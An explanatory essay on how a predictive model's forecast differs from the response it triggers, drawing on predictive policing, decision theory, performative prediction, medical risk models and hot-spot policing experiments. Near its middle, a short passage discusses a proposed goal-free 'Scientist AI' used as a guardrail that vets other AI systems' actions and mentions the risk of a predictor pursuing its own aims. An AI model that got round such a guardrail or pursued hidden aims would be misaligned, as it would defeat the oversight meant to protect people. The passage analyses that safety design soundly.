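# Choosing what a model's predictions may trigger, separately from the predictions

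## The forecast and the response are two separate choices

A predictive model estimates how likely an event is, such as a burglary on a particular street or a pupil leaving school early. Police forces, schools, hospitals and technology companies use such models to decide where to direct their attention. An estimate has no effect until someone decides what action it should trigger and who will carry it out. An organisation can change this decision without changing the model.

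Suppose a model flags one city block for burglary tonight. The block might be a square 500 feet on each side, as on the maps of one early American product described in *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the US National Academies' record of a June 2024 workshop. A sergeant could just mention the block at the briefing before a shift, a marked police car could spend the evening there, the city could repair a broken street light, or officers could stop and search people who walk through. The predicted probability is the same in all four cases, but a false alarm wastes a minute of the sergeant's time in the first and leads officers to search an innocent person in the last.

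A *forecast* is the model's estimate of how likely an outcome is for a person, place or time. An *action channel* is the kind of response that a forecast may trigger, together with whoever carries it out. "Action channel" is a convenient label here, since criminologists mostly write of a response, a tactic or an intervention. The model computes a probability p = f(x) from data x about a city block, and a separate rule π turns that probability into an action, a = π(p). A software company can improve f and a police chief can replace π independently of each other.

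### What accuracy covers

Accuracy has two components, calibration and ranking, and a model can have one without the other. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event happens, so about 5 in 100 of the blocks given a 5 percent forecast have a burglary that night. It ranks well if the blocks where burglaries occur tend to have higher scores than the blocks where none do. A model that gave every block the citywide average would be well calibrated but useless for choosing between blocks. Doubling all of a good model's scores would ruin its calibration without changing its ranking.

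Researchers often measure how well a tool ranks cases by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Burghart (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of risk assessment tools that police officers use, and reports a pooled AUC of 0.67 across 29 studies and 256,125 people. At that level, the person for whom the event did not happen has the higher score in roughly one pair out of three. Studies by the tools' own developers reported better performance than independent studies did.

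Neither measure shows whether a patrol would prevent a burglary on the flagged block (the treatment effect) or how high the forecast must be before a patrol is worth sending (the action threshold). Research on predictive policing has mostly ignored both questions. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee, Bradford and Posch, 2024) collected 161 studies. Youngsub Lee told the National Academies workshop that 155 of them ran algorithms on old crime data without considering which police responses, if any, could reduce the crimes. Six tested a prediction and a response together in the field, and only three of the six checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. Their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. Lee concluded that matching the intervention to the prediction is a key element of success. That is plausible, but the six studies support it only weakly because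 they differ in their data, target crimes and tactics all at once.

### The parts of an action channel

An action channel has several settings, and whoever runs the system can change them one at a time. For the flagged block they might look like this:

| Response | Who acts | Who needs to see the forecast | Voluntary or coercive | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention at roll-call | Each officer, at will | The whole shift | Depends on the officer | Depends on the officer |
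| Marked car | Two patrol officers | A dispatcher | No direct compulsion | Yes, the car drives away |
| Street light repair | City works crew | A city planner | No compulsion | Yes, though there is rarely a reason to |
| Stop and search | Patrol officers | The officers on the street | Coercive | No |

Police can respond to a concentration of crime in many ways besides patrol. The National Academies' *The Landscape of Proactive Policing* (2018) reproduces a 2008 survey in which 176 American police agencies reported what they did at such places. Where the problem was robbery, 91 percent used directed patrol, in which officers spend extra time visibly present, 93 percent analysed the problem, 80 percent targeted known offenders and 29 percent ran decoy operations. At drug locations, 87 percent used undercover drug purchases and stings, compared with 18 percent at robbery locations. Most agencies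 clearly used several of these responses, which makes it hard to tell which of them worked.

The response can also come from someone other than the police. Landlords, housing agencies, building inspectors and business owners have some control over what happens at a place, often under civil rather than criminal law. Police in southern California, for instance, used regulations to get the operators of nuisance motels to manage them more responsibly.

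Showing someone a score can affect what they do even when no order comes with it. At a National Academies workshop, Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City Police Department gave the example of threat scores, which warn officers that a person they are about to deal with may be dangerous. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) reports his concern that such a score, while it can prompt sensible precautions, can also lead an officer to escalate an encounter needlessly, possibly to the use of force. Operation LASER in Los Angeles had a related weakness. The department gave officers pictures and details of the people with the highest risk scores but left each officer to decide what to do on meeting them, and practice varied widely. The programme ended after an inspector general found no strong evidence that it had reduced crime, and after civil rights concerns arose about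 inconsistent enforcement. A department that doesn't specify a response to a score has still made a choice, which is to let each officer decide.

The difference between an offer and a threat matters most when the forecast is about a person. In a 2026 review of the evidence, the think tank R Street concludes that the record of person-based prediction "relies almost entirely on how agencies act on the prediction". It compares focused deterrence with a programme in Pasco County, Florida. In focused deterrence, police and community partners meet the people at highest risk of violence, warn them directly and offer them social services. A systematic review of two dozen evaluations found that most such programmes reduced violence. In Pasco County, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to flag likely future offenders, some of them minors, and sent deputies to their homes repeatedly, often at night.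 Former deputies said they were told to press people until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the office settled a federal lawsuit, acknowledged violating residents' constitutional rights and permanently ended the programme.

R Street holds that the underlying data were not what separated focused deterrence from Pasco's program. But the two differed in whom they targeted as well as in how they treated them. Focused deterrence usually starts from gangs and other groups that police already know to be violent, whereas Pasco's algorithm picked out individuals. Only a study that holds the forecast fixed and varies the response can separate the effects of the forecast and the response.

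### How much of the chain to automate

Another setting is how much the machine does without anyone's approval. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work of an automated system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Within one system, each stage can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

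In the burglary example, crime reports might enter the database (acquisition) and the model might compute tonight's probabilities (analysis), both without human involvement. A sergeant then picks a response from several options (selection), and two officers drive to the block (implementation). If the department later lets the software assign the car, it automates selection and leaves the other stages, including the forecast, unchanged.

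Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging a design first by how it affects the performance of the people who use it, then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the severity of the consequences. Good performance at the analysis stage is not enough reason to automate selection. By these criteria, a department could reasonably let software reorder a patrol route without review but require a supervisor's approval before it sends anyone to a family's front door.

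### Hot spots, problem-solving and displacement

Much of the field evidence on responses comes from policing, where the idea of a hot spot is older than predictive software. A *hot spot* is a small place where crime concentrates, such as a building, a street segment or a cluster of addresses. The National Academies quote a finding from the late 1980s that about 3 percent of a city's addresses can produce more than half of all requests for police. Troubled neighbourhoods often contain many blocks without crime, and prosperous areas have hot spots too. Predictive policing overlaps heavily with hot-spot policing, but its forecasts are usually narrower, covering a particular type of crime within a particular time window.

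Knowing where crime concentrates does not reveal why. Herman Goldstein, who founded *problem-oriented policing*, made a broader criticism in *Improving Policing* (1979): police forces suffered from a "means over ends" syndrome, putting more effort into improving their organisation and methods than into what their work achieved. He wanted them to find out why a problem keeps recurring and then change its causes. John Eck and William Spelman turned this into a four-step procedure, SARA, which they developed with the police of Newport News, Virginia, in 1987.

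*The SARA Model*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes the four steps of scanning, analysis, response and assessment. Scanning means identifying a recurring problem and confirming that it exists, and analysis means studying the events and conditions that precede and accompany it. On the flagged block, officers might notice that burglaries recur every winter, learn that the burglars come through an unlit alley, get the city to light it, and count burglaries the next winter to see whether to try something else. The COPS Office, the part of the US Department of Justice that promotes community policing, accordingly asks agencies to treat arrest as only one of many possible responses.

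In Newport News, downtown robberies fell by 39 percent and apartment burglaries by 35 percent, according to R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 4*. Those falls alone do not show what would have happened without the programme. Problem-solving is also difficult to keep up. The National Academies found many programmes with weak analysis that slid back into traditional tactics, and Goldstein (2003) complained that people were using his term for initiatives that had little to do with his original concept. The label a study gives a programme is therefore a poor guide to what the officers did.

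Any response tied to a place invites the objection that crime will simply move. *Displacement* is a shift of crime to another place, time, target or method in response to prevention. In his critique *Policing Predictive Policing* (2017), the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson takes the objection seriously and gives two replies. A car thief who finds a patrol car in the way faces more effort and risk, which may stop a crime of opportunity but not a committed thief. And if crime does rise on the next block, an updated forecast will flag that block. Crime can also fall at places or times that the prevention did not target, perhaps because offenders cannot tell where the extra policing ends. This is called *diffusion of benefits*. Both effects can follow any response to the flagged block, so researchers have to look for them in the surrounding streets, as they did in Bogotá.

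### How the distinction entered the debate on predictive policing

Ferguson also made the most explicit case for deciding on the response first. In his 2017 article, he observed that police who adopt a predictive strategy have partly answered a larger question about how society should deal with crime, without being asked to. In *Predictive Policing Theory* (2019), he argued that buying a predictive tool amounts to choosing a theory of policing. He held that before comparing models, a department should decide what type of response makes sense in its community, and whether it wants its officers to be agents of social control, civic problem-solvers or community partners.

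He illustrated the argument with three products that loosely match three policing traditions. PredPol borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks and produced boxes on a map for officers to patrol, which fits hot-spot policing. Risk Terrain Modeling looks for features of the physical environment associated with crime, such as petrol stations that stay open late, so it suits problem-solving. HunchLab forecast areas of risk and came with suggestions for how police might respond, which loosely parallels community-based policing.

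At the 2024 National Academies workshop, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, a former police officer, said that predictive policing consists of predictive analytics and, "even more essentially", a police response. In Philadelphia, he and a colleague found that in the two weeks after a shooting, another within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely than expected. The project did not prevent repeat shootings, mainly, Ratcliffe said, because police resources were limited. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, the research agency that had funded early predictive tools, said her agency had hoped forecasts would lead police to the root causes of hot spots. Instead, she said, they too often led to over-policing, and the field needed guidance on what officers should do with a prediction.

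The two choices are separate, but they affect each other, partly because of the form of the output. From a box on a map and a time of day, a department can learn where to send a car but not that a light there is broken, so a tool bought for patrol makes patrol the easy option. Ferguson suggested in 2017 that police could ask why the box is there, for example whether the area is dark or close to bars, but noted that they had not used the technology this way.

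The other reason is feedback. If a model learns from arrests, officers who respond to its forecast with stops and arrests create new records for the same place. R Street warns that the place can then stay "hot" whatever the true level of crime. Installing a street light there would not add arrest records. In *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, the slides for his workshop talk, Ferguson recommended keeping crimes that the police themselves discover out of the model's data, and widening the responses beyond deterrence to include changes to the environment that creates the risk. He also would not let a forecast count towards the suspicion that officers need for a stop, though the model could still flag the block and a patrol car could still go there.

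## Why an accurate forecast does not settle what to do

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing between actions with uncertain results, and a forecast supplies only part of what the rule requires. A decision-maker lists the possible actions, estimates how likely each outcome would be under each one, and picks the action a that maximises

Σ_y P(y | x, do(a)) × u(a, y)

For the flagged block, x is everything the police department knows about it, such as past burglaries, lighting and the time of year. The action a is one of the available responses, including doing nothing. The outcome y is either a burglary tonight or no burglary, and Σ_y means adding up over both. The utility u(a, y) is the value of outcome y after action a, including any drawbacks of the action itself. For example, a night without a burglary is worth a little less if a patrol car was on the block, because the officers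 could have been somewhere else.

P(y | x, do(a)) is the probability of outcome y on a block like this one if the department takes action a. The "do" notation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, marks an action that someone deliberately sets rather than one that merely appears in the records.

### What an ordinary forecast leaves out

A model trained on past records normally estimates P(y | x), which is how often the outcome followed in past cases with the same features. Police officers and doctors were already acting in those cases, so the figure is an average over whatever they used to do:

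P(y | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) × P(y | x, a)

Suppose a police department has sent a car to one block every Friday for years, and burglaries there are rare on Fridays. The model will forecast a low risk for next Friday. But the risk may be low because the car is there, in which case a commander who withdraws it because of the forecast would raise the risk.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had given such patients intensive care in the past, and many had done well. Sending them home would have removed the care that made their risk low.

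Adding the past action to the model as another variable does not help much. A New Zealand model of heart disease, fitted to the records of over 400,000 people, includes whether a person takes blood pressure medication. For one woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11 percent. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the figure to 8 percent. Doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out and which also raises the risk of heart disease, so the lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking it. In general, P(y | x, a), the risk among people who received action a, can differ from P(y | x, do(a)), the risk if a doctor gives a to this person.

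Fitting the model only to untreated people has the same defect. Van Geloven and colleagues note that this would again give about 8 percent. They also cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 used data only from patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Doctors can't learn from such data how those patients would have fared without the machine.

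As a remedy, they propose estimating the risk separately under each option a doctor is considering. Ordinary prediction methods can do this only with data from randomised trials, which tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patient. With any other data, the estimate depends on assumptions about why people received the treatment they did.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

An accurate forecast is enough for some decisions, but not for those that depend on what the action will cause. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy morning needs only the probability of rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, which can't be learned from a weather forecast.

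Their equation for the difference uses X₀ for the action, Y for the outcome and, in the lettering used here, V for the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dV/dX₀ = ∂V/∂X₀ + (∂V/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂V/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the action on the payoff for a given outcome. An umbrella is useful only if it rains, so calculating this term requires a prediction of the outcome, Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Umbrellas have no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ = 0 and a prediction is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so ∂V/∂X₀ = 0 and the decision depends only on whether the dance brings rain.

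Most responses to a crime forecast, such as sending a patrol, cost money whatever happens and are also meant to change whether the crime happens. Paying a glazier to be on call for broken windows would be closer to carrying an umbrella in the rain, since it limits the damage from a burglary without affecting the burglar.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement among elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so the operation is only worthwhile for patients who live long enough to benefit. Using insurance claims for 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, they built and tested a model to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months afterwards. They then simulated replacing the 10 percent of patients at highest risk with lower-risk eligible patients. Across Medicare, the change would avoid 10,512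 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would not have died in that period.

They had to take care to keep this a pure prediction problem. They excluded deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. They also looked for signs that the riskiest patients needed new joints more than others did, such as more visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no significant difference. If the riskiest patients had needed the surgery more, predicted mortality alone would have been a poor guide to who should have the operation.

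### Two channels and their action thresholds

An invented example shows how the choice of action channel can matter more than the quality of the forecast. Let the harm from some event be 100, and let p be a person's *baseline risk*, the chance of the event if nobody does anything beyond current practice. Channel A, perhaps an offer of help, halves the risk and costs each flagged person 2. Channel B, perhaps something coercive, cuts the risk by 60 percent and costs each flagged person 15. The net value of each channel is the harm it prevents minus its cost:

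- Channel A: 0.5 × p × 100 − 2 = 50p − 2
- Channel B: 0.6 × p × 100 − 15 = 60p − 15

The action threshold is the value of p at which the net value is zero, so it equals the cost divided by the product of the harm and the share of risk removed. The threshold is 2/50 = 0.04 for A and 15/60 = 0.25 for B.

| Baseline risk p | Net value of A | Net value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1 | −13.8 |
| 0.04 | 0 | −12.6 |
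| 0.20 | 8 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 23 | 15 |
| 1.00 | 48 | 45 |

At p = 0.2, using A gains 8 and using B loses 3, although B prevents more of the harm. A's advantage over B is 13 − 10p, which is positive for every probability from 0 to 1, so a more accurate forecast could not make B the better choice.

Accuracy still has some value here, but only where it changes what someone does. If 100 people each have a risk of 0.2 as far as the organisation can tell, offering A to all of them gains 800. A better model might divide them into 50 people at 0.3 and 50 at 0.1, but both groups are above A's threshold, so everyone still gets the offer and the total is still 800. A perfect model would pick out the 20 people who will experience the event, and offering A only to them would gain 960, which is 160 more than with the rough forecast. Offering B to the same 20 people would gain 900, so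 B gains less than A even with a perfect model.

The result depends on how much each channel reduces the risk and what it costs. If B removed 80 percent of the risk, it would beat A for anyone with a baseline risk above about 0.43, and a model that could identify those people would be worth paying for. An organisation therefore needs to estimate its channels' effects and costs before it can tell how accurate its forecasts need to be.

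### Baseline risk and treatment effect

Both channels in this example remove a fixed share of the risk, so the people at highest risk gain the most. Real responses may not work that way. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper by more than thirty researchers, set out two rules for deciding whom to act on. Y(0) is the outcome for a person if no one acts and Y(1) is the outcome if someone does, so the *treatment effect* is Y(1) − Y(0). For a harmful outcome, where a reduction is the goal, the rules are:

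- Targeting by baseline risk: act if E[Y(0) | x] > t
- Targeting by treatment effect: act if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x] > t

E[… | x] means the average among people with features x, and t is a cut-off that depends on costs or on how many people the programme can serve. The rules can choose different people. Suppose an offer of help costs 2, as in channel A, and lowers one man's risk from 40 to 39 percent and another's from 20 to 10 percent. If the harm is 100, helping the first man loses 1 and helping the second gains 8, but targeting by risk would put the first man ahead.

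An American unemployment programme scored claimants from 1 to 20 by their predicted time on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Black and colleagues evaluated the programme in 2003, using a model that predicted better than other states' models. They found that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. A more accurate prediction of that length would not have sent the services to the people who benefited most.

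The evidence from Cook County, Illinois, is more favourable to risk scores. For a time the county recommended supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring, for defendants whose predicted risk of missing court or committing a new crime was above a threshold. Liu, Raji and colleagues report estimates that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, as the policy assumed. But the effect also differed considerably by race, and was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. A single risk threshold for everyone therefore gave up some of the possible benefit. They warn that these estimates are not enough to base a policy on, and that choosing defendants by how much supervision would help them would raise questions of fairness.

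Baseline risk is much easier to estimate than a treatment effect, which is one reason organisations use it. No one can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person, so estimating the effect always requires comparing different people. The comparison is valid only if similar people had some chance of getting either response, and nothing unrecorded influenced both the response and the outcome. The response to one person must also not affect other people's outcomes. Place-based policing may well violate this condition, since a patrol that pushes burglary to the next block changes the outcome there too.

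Good estimates of the effect may also go unused. In one large pilot study, researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool that suggested the most effective employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

### Choosing between several actions

A decision-maker with several possible responses also has to work out which one would help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) models this with a planner, such as a college official who wants students to return for a second year. Each student has hidden states, such as whether they have enough money and whether they know enough mathematics. The official can pay for an action, such as financial aid or tutoring, that fixes one state, but first has to choose what to measure. The *prediction value* of a measurement is how well it forecasts the outcome. Its *action value*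 is the expected improvement in outcomes from acting on it in the best way, minus the cost of the actions.

Their simplest case has two hidden states, and the student succeeds only if both are good. Put into the terms of the college example, let each state be bad for a quarter of students, independently of the other. Of 16 students, 9 then have both enough money and enough mathematics, 3 lack only money, 3 lack only mathematics and 1 lacks both. Count each extra success as worth 1 and let each action cost 0.5. The official could measure any of three things:

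| What the official learns | Students whose outcome it predicts correctly | Best action | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will fail (a perfect forecast) | 16 of 16 | Do nothing | 0 |
| Who lacks money | 13 of 16 | Aid for 4 students, which rescues 3 | 1 |
| Who lacks only mathematics | 12 of 16 | Tutoring for 3 students, which rescues 3 | 1.5 |

The perfect forecast identifies the 7 students who will fail but not why. Tutoring all of them would cost 3.5 and rescue only 3, and giving them all aid would do no better, so the official's best course is to do nothing. Knowing who lacks only mathematics helps the official improve outcomes the most, even though it is the least predictive of the three. Liu, Barocas and colleagues call this a *pivotal* measurement because it shows that a particular action would be enough. Their medical example is the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which, unlike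 a cough, indicates which treatment to give.

They then prove a general result for outcomes that depend on any number of yes-or-no states. An action is *sufficient* if it produces a good outcome for everyone, whatever their hidden states. If a sufficient action exists, no measurement is more useful for acting than a forecast of the outcome. If none exists, some other measurement is strictly better, as long as an action costs less than a success is worth. The proof constructs such a measurement, which marks only the people who would otherwise fail and whom the planner's chosen action would rescue. This saves the cost of acting on everyone else. Similarly, when a planner can take several measurements, replacing an outcome forecast with another measurement improves the set unless the forecast is redundant or a sufficient action exists in the cases where the forecast matters.

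The theorem shows that money spent on finding out why students fail can be worth more than money spent on predicting which ones will. In the example, this is true even when the prediction is already perfect. But the theorem does not show that a college would do better without its forecasts, because it compares an outcome forecast with any measurement one could imagine. A real college may have no test that separates students who lack only mathematics from those who lack both, and unlike the planner in the model, it will not know exactly how the hidden states combine.

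### When risk alone is enough

Supporters of prediction can fairly reply that in many decisions the organisation already knows roughly what its action does. A forecast of baseline risk is then enough, provided that the costs are known and the benefit of acting rises with risk. Channel A meets both conditions. Its benefit is 50p and its cost is the same for everyone, so ranking people by risk gives the same list as ranking them by benefit. A sufficient action also meets them, because it removes the whole risk. Liu, Raji and colleagues give the example of a programme in Los Angeles that predicts who is about to become homeless so it can offer them a large cash payment. If the payment is nearly always enough to keep people housed, the programme only needs to find the people who would otherwise lose their homes.

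The same forecast can meet the conditions for one action but not for another. Detaining a defendant before trial prevents almost any new offence outside jail during that time, so the crime prevented is roughly the baseline risk, although the harm to the defendant is severe. The effect of supervised release is uncertain and varies with the programme. A risk score that is a fair guide to how much crime detention would prevent is therefore a much weaker guide to how much supervision would prevent.

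*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic forecasts in pretrial detention could reduce every category of crime while also reducing the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. It adds that achieving such gains requires "being clear about the link between predictions and decisions". *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) calculates the social return on algorithmic interventions in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case the benefit per dollar of net public spending was infinite, meaning that the intervention produced benefits at no net cost to the government. The paper concludes that such systems deserve much more research and careful evaluation, and does not recommend expanding these particular ones on the strength of the figures. Its calculations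 cover forecasts together with the actions they led to, so they are evidence that some combinations work very well, but not that a forecast will do good whatever it triggers.

There can also be moral reasons to put the people at highest risk first. A city might give housing to those in the greatest danger on the street even if others would benefit more from it. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept such reasons but want organisations to state them openly rather than present a moral priority as efficiency. Where efficiency is the aim, an organisation can test the assumption that people at higher risk benefit more by running a trial that includes people at low, medium and high risk and comparing how much each group benefits.

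### Forecasts that change what they predict

When a forecast triggers an action, that action can change whether the forecast comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this effect its name in machine learning. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is called a performative utterance because saying it is the act of apologising. In the paper's main example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

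*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital forecasts. When a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will die can fulfil itself if it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The effect of a forecast depends on how people respond to it. When a higher interest rate would cause a borrower's predicted default, a longer repayment period might prevent it.

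The bank could also forecast default separately for each interest rate it might charge, which means estimating P(y | x, do(a)). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests this solution but points to a harder problem. Customers may change their financial behaviour to get a better score, and the patterns in the bank's old data then stop holding. A prediction can also change behaviour without anyone trying to game it. If a navigation app predicts that a country road is the fastest way home from a concert and enough drivers take it, the road fills up and the prediction becomes wrong.

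Perdomo and colleagues describe the effect with a function D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The error that matters is then the model's average error on the data it brings about, which they call the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a single case and ℓ measures the model's error on it. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from using it would produce the same model.

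A biased coin illustrates the difference. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model's forecast probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. In the table, μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and X = +1.

| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
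| Trained before use, θ = μ | 60% | 62% |
| Stable, θ = μ/(1 − ε) | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Optimal, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) | 66.7% | 63.3% |

With repeated retraining, the forecast moves from 60 to 62 to 62.4 percent and converges to 62.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the error function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without those conditions, it may never converge. The optimal model, which has the lowest average squared error, overstates the chance of heads because doing so makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If heads stood for default, the most accurate model would owe part of its accuracy to making risky customers riskier and safe customers safer.

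Low performative risk does not mean that a model helps people. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out that the original performative prediction framework does not cover the case in which nobody deploys a model. One can therefore use it to compare models with each other, but not to define the effect of introducing a model.

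Calibration does not settle what to do either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, as long as the outcome has a bounded range. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. But Perdomo also proves that calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes and may have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose, as an extreme case, that depositors' reactions make a bank run happen with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. Forecasts of 1, 50 and 99 percent would then all be perfectly calibrated. The 50 percent forecast is the least informative, and depositors would much prefer 1 percent, but checking calibration would not distinguish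 the three.

### How a good medical model can do harm

Medicine has the clearest account of how this can hurt people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the hospital to give it to fewer people. The example rests on a real finding that fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the steps. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones.

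1. Under the old policy, everyone receives radiotherapy. Six months later, 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours are alive, compared with 40 percent of those with fast-growing tumours.
2. Researchers train a model on these records. It correctly predicts 60 and 40 percent.
3. The hospital decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis, reasoning that the side effects are worthwhile for people who will live longer. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy.
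4. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so survival in that group stays at 60 percent. It was helping the other group, whose survival falls to 20 percent.
5. The hospital checks how well the model ranks patients. The gap between the groups has widened, so the AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71.

Overall survival has fallen from 50 to 40 percent, while the hospital's check shows an improvement. The model correctly predicted who would die sooner, and the harm came from withholding treatment because of that prediction. If the hospital had continued the radiotherapy and used the prediction only to decide whom to offer an early conversation about end-of-life care, survival would have stayed at 50 percent.

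A model's AUC can also fall because the treatment it triggers works. Suppose a hospital that previously treated no one starts giving an effective drug to the patients the model ranks at highest risk. Many of them now avoid the outcome, so their outcome rate moves closer to that of the other patients and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though using it had helped patients.

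Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then for every group of patients either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. Stable calibration is a sign that the model had no effect on patients. In the radiotherapy example, calibration would have been the more useful check, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for a group in which only 20 percent survived. But a change in calibration can have other causes, such as a different mix of patients or a new drug.

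The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. In that setting, the problem can arise without extreme assumptions. In the paper's simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment was beneficial on average. The paper does not document a hospital where this has happened, but it notes that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, a kind of policy that can cause this harm.

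They recommend testing the model in a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to it and compares how the patients of both groups fare. They found that guidance from American and European medicines regulators on monitoring AI tools focused mostly on predictive performance instead.

### AI systems that only predict

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes making advanced AI safer by separating prediction from action. It describes a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would build theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. The system could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an action they propose would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability were low enough. This design could remove the danger that the predictor pursues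 its own aims. The objection is that a prediction still changes events if people act on it, as drivers do with a traffic forecast. The guardrail is itself an action channel, with an action threshold that someone has to set, and it needs an estimate of P(harm | x, do(a)), the probability of harm if the other system carries out the proposed action.

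## Patrol, problem-solving or known offenders: hot-spot experiments in Jacksonville and Philadelphia

Police in two American cities have tested several responses to the same kind of forecast. In early 2009 the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, tried two tactics at its most violent places, and in 2010 the Philadelphia police tried three. Both experiments randomly assigned places to a tactic or to ordinary policing, so later differences in violence are due either to the tactic or to luck. Analysts made the forecasts without predictive software, by mapping where violence had clustered in the previous year or two and assuming that it would continue there.

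In Jacksonville, street violence fell after problem-oriented policing, but in Philadelphia the same tactic had no detectable effect. The only significant result in Philadelphia came from concentrating on known offenders.

### Jacksonville: one list of places, two responses

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Different Policing Strategies at Hot Spots*, Taylor, Koper and Woods describe how analysts used crime records from 2006 to May 2008 to find 83 small places with frequent street violence, excluding domestic violence. The average hot spot covered 0.02 square miles, about ten American football fields. Each had an average of 26 violent street crimes a year, according to a conference presentation by Koper (2011). The researchers randomly assigned 22 places to problem-oriented policing, 21 to directed patrol and 40 to normal policing for 90 days.

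In the patrol group, officers worked in pairs, in separate cars, and covered one to three neighbouring hot spots on the days and hours that analysts judged riskiest. Each hot spot got an average of 53 extra officer-hours a week. The officers had no specific instructions on how to police the area, and they spent the time on patrol, door-knocking, traffic stops and pedestrian checks. Koper reports that activities officers initiated themselves rose by 191 percent and field interviews, in which an officer stops and questions someone, rose by 85 percent.

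The problem-solving group had 60 officers and four crime analysts. After three days of training, they worked on problem-solving full time, seven days a week. Depending on the place, they got property managers to improve lighting or put up fences, enforced building codes, cleaned up, organised residents or investigated particular suspects. In *Can Policing Increase Participation?*, a later study of the same experiment, Naftel (2025) adds that supervisors discouraged these officers from relying on enforcement. Commanders had also picked them partly for their good relations with the community, whereas the patrol officers were those available and willing to work overtime.

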